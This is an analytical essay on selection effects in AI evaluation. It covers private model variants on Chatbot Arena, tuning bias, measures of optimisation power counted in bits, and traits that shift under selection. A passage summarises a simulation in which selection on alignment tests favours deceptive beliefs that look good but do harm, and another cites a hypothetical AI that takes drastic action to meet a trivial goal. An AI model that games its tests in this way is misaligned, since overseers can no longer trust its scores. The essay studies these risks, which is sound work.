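### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each language model's strength from its wins and losses. A model that leads another by 50 points wins about 57% of the votes between them.

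Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. They collected 5,864 matchups between January and March 2025 and identified the hidden models by asking them "Who are you?" Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Choosing one of Meta's 27 variants would be 4.8 bits of selection, and choosing one of all 43 would be 5.4.

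In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the effect was only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it would disappear as new votes came in.

The two estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Arena's figure assumes that all the variants are equally good, so the winner is ahead only by luck. Singh and colleagues assumed that the variants really differ. Their appendix gives a formula for the noise in a score based on *n* votes:

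standard deviation of the noise ≈ 347 / √*n* points

With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a variant's score is 6.3 points. The best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high, which is close to Arena's figure. The appendix also covers variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best of 50 would then score about 47 points above the average, with 43 of those points coming from real differences and 4 from luck.

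Collecting new votes would remove the 4 points but not the 43. An unsigned note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes this distinction and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. It also objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the variants are assumed to differ. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the variants actually differ.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them, but the 17-point gap is within the normal uncertainty. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and that gap is more likely to be real.

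Even if most of the gain is real, a company with 27 tries has an advantage over an equally good company with one. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and called the policy of private testing undisclosed. Arena replied that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It also promised that, after large private tests, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

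Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that Arena's first response ignored the companies' ability to hide low scores. Without those scores, nobody can tell whether a company's typical model is good or whether the company found one good model among dozens.

### Are the winning methods better?

A published method can look better than the standard one because its inventors tuned it more. Suppose a new optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) is exactly as good as the old one, and a team tries 64 settings for the new one and 4 for the old. If scores are normally distributed across settings, the new optimiser's best result will be 1.3 standard deviations higher on average. Giving both the same number of tries removes this advantage.

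If researchers publish only successes, a published gain can be due to luck even when tuning is equal. If 100 teams each test a worthless change fairly and only the luckiest team publishes, its measured gain will typically be 2.5 standard errors above zero. That gain would pass the usual test of statistical significance but would probably vanish if another team repeated the experiment.

Retesting models on new data can't reveal whether some were tuned more carefully than others. The image classifiers that Recht and colleagues retested kept their ranking on new images, so the field had selected models that really were better. But a model with better-tuned hyperparameters would also keep its lead on new images, even if the idea its inventors promoted contributed nothing.

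Tuning usually, but not always, finds settings that also work well on new data. A search overtunes when it replaces one setting with another that scores better on the validation data but does worse on new data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overtuning in about 60% of searches. Neural networks were more prone to it than most of the simpler methods.

A method can also do better on the shared test without being better at much else. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts with an AI judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and no human voters, so the result may not carry over to its own leaderboard. Still, if every company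 chooses its models by the same votes, models across the field will tend towards whatever those voters like.

### A simulation of successive generations

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated what might happen if alignment tests determined which models shaped the next generation. Each model in the simulation is a collection of "beliefs", not a real AI model. Each belief has two numbers, one for how good it looks on the test and one for how much good it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm. In each generation, models with higher test scores are more likely to be copied.

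The simplest version draws both numbers from normal distributions with a correlation of ρ. The share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

If the test is unrelated to real value (ρ = 0), 25% of beliefs are deceptive at the start of the simulation, and selection raises this to about 35% by the end. The share is unlikely to go much above 50%, because half of all good-looking beliefs are harmful when ρ = 0. With a perfect test (ρ = 1), no belief is deceptive.

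The final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21% across a wide range of selection strengths, although strong selection got there faster. This is because every new model in this version is an exact copy of an old one, so extra generations add no bits of selection. If a population starts with 100 models, selecting one of them is 6.6 bits, however many generations it takes.

Eicher then added mutation, which sometimes replaces a model's belief with a random one. Under the strongest selection, mutation raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But with mutation, increasing selection from the weakest level to the strongest improved only the test score, while real value fell slightly, from −0.058 to −0.083.

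In one of the more alarming results, Eicher reports that the share of deceptive beliefs rose to 31.8% when 10% of beliefs came from a deceptive group. The increase is hard to interpret because the 10% includes only members of that group, while the 31.8% includes any belief that looks good and does harm. Some beliefs from the neutral group fit that description from the start, so the true increase must be smaller.

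Eicher also tested possible remedies. Changing the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and reduced real value. Making the test better at recognising real value lowered the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but lowered test scores. Combining both measures with mutation lowered the deceptive share by 8.7 points and increased real value without a significant change in test scores. Eicher concludes that the measures reinforce one another, but did not test them in pairs, so it's unclear from the experiment whether all three are necessary. Part of the benefit also comes from the combined version's assumption that evaluators keep getting better at recognising harmful beliefs.

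## What does a count of bits fail to measure?

A company that kept a perfect record of every run, checkpoint and test would know exactly how many candidates it had. The count of bits would still leave out a lot, starting with how good the other candidates were.

### The same model at 6 bits and at 1 bit

A developer draws learning rates at random from a wide range, and the best model scores 80% on a test. Only one run in 64 from that range scores that high, so the model is a 6-bit result by Yudkowsky's measure. Another developer knows roughly where the good learning rates lie and draws from a narrower range, in which half of all runs reach 80%. A model with the same weights is a 1-bit result when compared with those runs.

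Adding bad candidates can raise the count. If the first developer trains 64 more models with learning rates so high that training fails, the sweep has 128 candidates, or 7 bits, but the developer still selects the same model.

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, readers argued about whether it is a defect that the bit count depends on what would have happened by default. One example was a robot that tidies a room. If the owner thinks the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot gets 11 bits for tidying it. If a flatmate would have tidied it half the time, the same work gets 1 bit. One reader objected that this makes optimisation partly a fact about the observer, because people imagine the default outcome. The reply was that an experiment can measure the default, by setting up the same messy room with and without the robot and recording what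 happens.

A sweep is already close to such an experiment, since the losing runs show what the base distribution looks like. But we can't determine by experiment which base to use. The two developers above could both measure their bases perfectly and still disagree by 5 bits. That difference measures the value of knowing the right range, which made a good result 32 times as likely. The remedy is to state the base with the count and to compare only counts that use the same base.

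A count of bits also doesn't always match how difficult a task is. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that each require 10 million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same, so only two strings qualify and success counts as 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form an audio file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, even though writing a song is hard and a short program solves the first task. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once. Someone who could only submit random strings to a tester would find it the harder one. Bits measure the difficulty of a blind search, which fairly describes trying 64 seeds but not the work of a developer who already knows what to do.

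### Hard to find and barely better

Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, objected that a count of bits measures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. Armstrong saw no reason to fear an AI whose solution took ten thousand more bits to reach than the best human one but was only slightly better.

Training runs provide milder cases. Given the spread between seeds that Lourie, He and Cho measured, the best of a million seeds would be a 20-bit result but would lower an image classifier's error rate by only about half a percentage point. A result worth few bits can also involve huge changes to the world. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads. Its success counts as about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a vast structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin is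 gone.

The best reply to Armstrong is that the small gain is a fact about the problem. If every solution has a value between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99, then 1 bit is enough to get one of those, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. A reader of Armstrong's post called it "a feature" that the measure reveals this. That seems right, but it means that judging the benefit or danger of a search from its bits also requires knowing how value varies among the candidates.

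Whether an improvement is tiny can depend on how it is measured. Someone who wants to maximise money and someone who wants to maximise the logarithm of money would rank all certain outcomes identically but disagree about the size of the gaps between them. A model with a 1% error rate is one percentage point more accurate than a model with a 2% error rate, but it also makes half as many mistakes. A count of bits based only on the ranking doesn't depend on which measure is used, because it leaves out the size of the gaps.

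### Measures that include value

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* and its readers considered several ways to bring the gaps back in. To compare them, take two sets of four equally likely models, with these scores out of 100:

- Narrow win: 50, 88, 89 and 90
- Clear win: 50, 51, 52 and 90

The best model gets 2 bits in both cases by Yudkowsky's measure.

| Measure, applied to the model that scores 90 | Narrow win | Clear win |
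|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's measure (bits) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Utility-weighted measure (bits) | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| The same, with an imaginary outcome worth −10,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Wentworth's measure, lead over the average in points (bits) | 10.75 | 29.25 |
| Wentworth's measure, scores written as fractions (bits) | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Standard deviations above the average | 0.64 | 1.73 |
| Share of the possible improvement | 0.52 | 0.75 |

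The utility-weighted measure is based on the average value of the base distribution, counted from the worst possible outcome. The number of bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of that average that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The result depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value, and is the same in any units. But as the table shows, the measure assigns fewer bits to a clear win than to a narrow one. When one model is far better than the rest, most of the average value comes from that model, so the fraction is close to 1 and the bits are close to 0.

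The result also depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome can't happen. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* warns that adding a terrible outcome with zero probability can make the measure arbitrarily low. But under the paper's own definition, the figure returns to Yudkowsky's instead. Scores of 50 and 90 are almost equally good compared with a disaster worth −10,000, so the weights stop mattering.

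Wentworth's approach turns values into probabilities. An outcome with value *u* gets a probability proportional to 2^*u*, so a code designed for those probabilities describes better outcomes in fewer bits:

length of description = constant − *u*

One more unit of value saves exactly one bit. This measure does reward the clear win more, but its bits are just the original scores relabeled, so they depend on the scale. Writing 90% as 0.9 instead of 90 divides every difference by a hundred.

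A reader suggested replacing bits with the number of standard deviations above the base distribution's average. This measure uses the gaps between scores and doesn't depend on their units. However, heavy-tailed scores may not have a standard deviation, and the measure still can't show whether the gain is worth having. The best of 64 seeds is 2.34 standard deviations above average whether the standard deviation is 10 points or a tenth of a point. For searches that get close to the best possible result, the same reader proposed the last measure in the table, which is the gain divided by the largest possible gain. This requires a known maximum. A test's maximum is 100%, but if some of its answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score lower.

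Bits are useful for safety because each bit of selection can at most double the probability of a trait. None of these replacements has that property, so a developer who wants to know both how far a sweep could have gone wrong and how much it gained needs a bit count and a separate measure of the gain.

Choosing between uncertain outcomes requires knowing how much each is worth, not just how they rank. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that a ranking alone can't settle a choice between gambles, such as an even chance of the best or third-best outcome against some mixture of the second and fourth. Averaging the bits gives an answer, but it may be a bad one. Suppose four equally likely models score 90, 89, 40 and 30, so they are worth 2, 1, 0.42 and 0 bits. A recipe that produces the best or third-best model with equal probability averages 1.21 bits, while one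 that always produces the second-best gets 1 bit. The first recipe has more bits, but its average score is 65, compared with 89 for the second.

### Traits outside the test

A count of bits doesn't show which traits the selection favoured. Six bits of selection for arithmetic and six bits for charm give the same count. Selection can also change traits that nobody tested.

If an untested trait and the score are both normally distributed with a correlation of ρ, each model's trait is the sum of a part that follows its score and a part that doesn't. In standard deviations from the mean:

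trait = ρ · (score) + √(1−ρ²) · (independent part)

Selection by score leaves the independent part alone, so

expected change in trait = ρ · (expected gain in score)

*Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020), a paper on search algorithms, credits this result to the statisticians David and Galambos. The best of 64 runs scores 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. A trait whose correlation with the score is 0.3 therefore rises by 0.3 × 2.34, or about 0.7 standard deviations. If the correlation is −0.3, the trait falls by the same amount.

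The formula for the variance shows how uncertain this is for any one model:

variance of the winner's trait = 1 − ρ² + ρ² · (variance of the winner's score)

With 64 candidates and a correlation of 0.3, the trait's standard deviation shrinks only from 1 to about 0.96. The winner has more of the trait than an average run about 77% of the time. A developer who found the trait in one selected model couldn't tell whether selection had caused it.

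A small shift in a trait matters more when only extreme values cause trouble. Suppose a tendency to exaggerate causes trouble only in the most extreme 1% of unselected models. After a shift of 0.7 standard deviations, nearly 5% of selected models would be in that range. This increase is still far below the 64-fold limit for rare traits, because the score is only loosely related to the trait.

Animal breeders use the same rule. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* (2025) calculates the response in a correlated trait as the response in the selected trait times the genetic correlation between them. A noisy measurement weakens both responses. If half the variance in a sweep's scores is noise unrelated to the correlated trait, and that trait has a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, the trait shifts by only 0.5 standard deviations.

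Breeders can estimate the correlation from records of many related animals, but AI developers usually can't, because they would have to measure the trait. They also can't safely assume that a good score goes with other good qualities. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six seeds on 460 hours of recordings. The share of words the models got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the same collection, but by 8.57 points on another collection, Common Voice. The seed that did best on the first collection did worst on the second.

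With six seeds, that reversal would happen by chance one time in six, so it doesn't establish a negative correlation. The error rate for Black speakers in a third dataset varied by 4.68 points between seeds. Ginjala and colleagues found that ordinary validation could identify seeds with unstable accuracy but not those that were unfair to some groups. The differences between seeds were smaller in most comparisons when the training data was larger and more varied.

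The formula also assumes that the trait rises steadily with the score. If this relationship changes among the highest scorers, as it can with heavy-tailed errors, a correlation measured on ordinary models may not apply to the selected model.

### Flaws that every candidate has

Selection cannot remove a defect that all the candidates share, however many bits it exerts. *ufakzeka-1* (Teke, 2026) describes such a defect in a Turkish chat model with 151 million weights. When a conversation already contained a wrong number, the model garbled its working as it recalculated the answer. Asked to check that 45 × 12 = 540, the released model reached 540 again and then wrote 650 on the result line. Teke found garbled working in every checkpoint inspected, even those whose final number was right. Choosing among these checkpoints by their final answers could have found one that gave the right number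 more often despite the flaw, but not one without the flaw.

Selection was never meant to fix such flaws, so the developer should redesign the recipe instead, though that may not work either. New training data fixed several of the model's other faults but not this one, and Teke suspects that the model is too small. Teke plans to test this on a larger model and acknowledges that some untried change to the data might have helped.

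It is also hard to tell a universal flaw from a very common one. If all 64 models in a sweep have the flaw, up to 4.6% of runs could still be free of it, at 95% confidence. A larger sweep might find a model without the flaw if the true share is above zero, but if it is zero, the extra runs would raise the bit count without removing the flaw.

### Comparisons that nobody ran

Selection can also happen when only one model exists. Statisticians know this problem from the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. One reader of the 2008 post noticed that Yudkowsky's measure has the same form, with a logarithm added. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to 4.3 bits.

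To calculate a p-value correctly, a researcher has to account for every test that could have produced a success. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that this includes tests the researcher never ran. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths problem about health care or one about the military. If the expected pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher looks at the data, runs the one test that seems reasonable and gets a significant result, but a different test would have seemed just as reasonable with other data.

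Gelman and Loken distinguish forking paths from "fishing", in which someone runs many tests and reports the best. A researcher who follows a forking path has run only one test and can honestly deny having fished. A sweep resembles fishing, and its candidates are easy to count, but many other decisions in AI development look more like forking paths.

Counting the checkpoints on record can understate selection when a developer stops a run early. Suppose a developer plans up to ten checkpoints and will stop at the first that passes a test. The third passes, so the record shows three checkpoints, or 1.6 bits. But any of the ten could have become the final model. If each checkpoint has a rare trait with probability *p*, the final model has it with probability at most 10*p*, not 3*p*, and the selection could be as much as 3.3 bits. A developer with no fixed rule, who stops because the training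 curve "looks flat", would have continued if it had looked different, and nobody can list the curves that would have led to each decision.

A count of bits can also miss selection based on an impression from a chat. Suppose a developer trains one model, talks to it for ten minutes, finds it unusually witty and releases it. The count is 0 bits. But the developer would have trained another model if this one had seemed dull, so the chat was a selection test, worth 1 bit if half of all models would have passed.

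The impression is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that only one model in 20 would seem as witty, which makes the wit a 4.3-bit result. The developer might have been equally impressed by tact, clear explanations or any of 17 other qualities. If each of these 20 qualities has an independent 1 in 20 chance of standing out, 64% of ordinary models would impress the developer with at least one, so being impressed by something is only a 0.6-bit result.

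The choice of tests can also depend on what a developer happens to see. Teke's model has nine release gates, and Teke added two of them after trying the model by hand and finding the failures they measure. This was sensible, but different conversations might have led to different gates, and readers can't tell from the list of nine which others were possible.

A full log of experiments doesn't solve this. The American Statistical Association stated that drawing valid conclusions from p-values requires knowing how many analyses the researchers conducted and which ones. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but added that one also needs to know what the researchers would have done with different data.

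One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers write down their choices before seeing any results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends it for studies that use AI models as subjects, where researchers choose the prompt, model, sampling settings, retries, method of reading the answers and metric. With three reasonable options for each, there are 729 possible experiments, and choosing freely among them could exert up to 9.5 bits of selection even if the researcher runs only one. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, also considers sensitivity analyses, which check whether a result holds up under other reasonable choices. For a model release, that could mean having several people chat with the model without knowing what impressed the first person.

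Developers can't preregister everything, since much of their work is reacting to surprises, but they can limit the feedback they act on. The bound for redesigned recipes, a factor of at most 2^*k* for *k* bits of feedback, covers every path the developer might have taken, including those never tried. A free-ranging chat, however, may convey far too many bits for the bound to be useful.

Forking paths also matter less when the differences are large. Gelman and Loken acknowledge that they wouldn't be a huge problem if real effects and samples were large and noise was low. Suppose two models score around 80% on separate sets of 5,000 questions, so the noise in the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Choosing freely among 729 ways to compare them could then add an average of at most 2.9 points to the difference by luck. That could easily produce a half-point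 lead, but not a ten-point lead.
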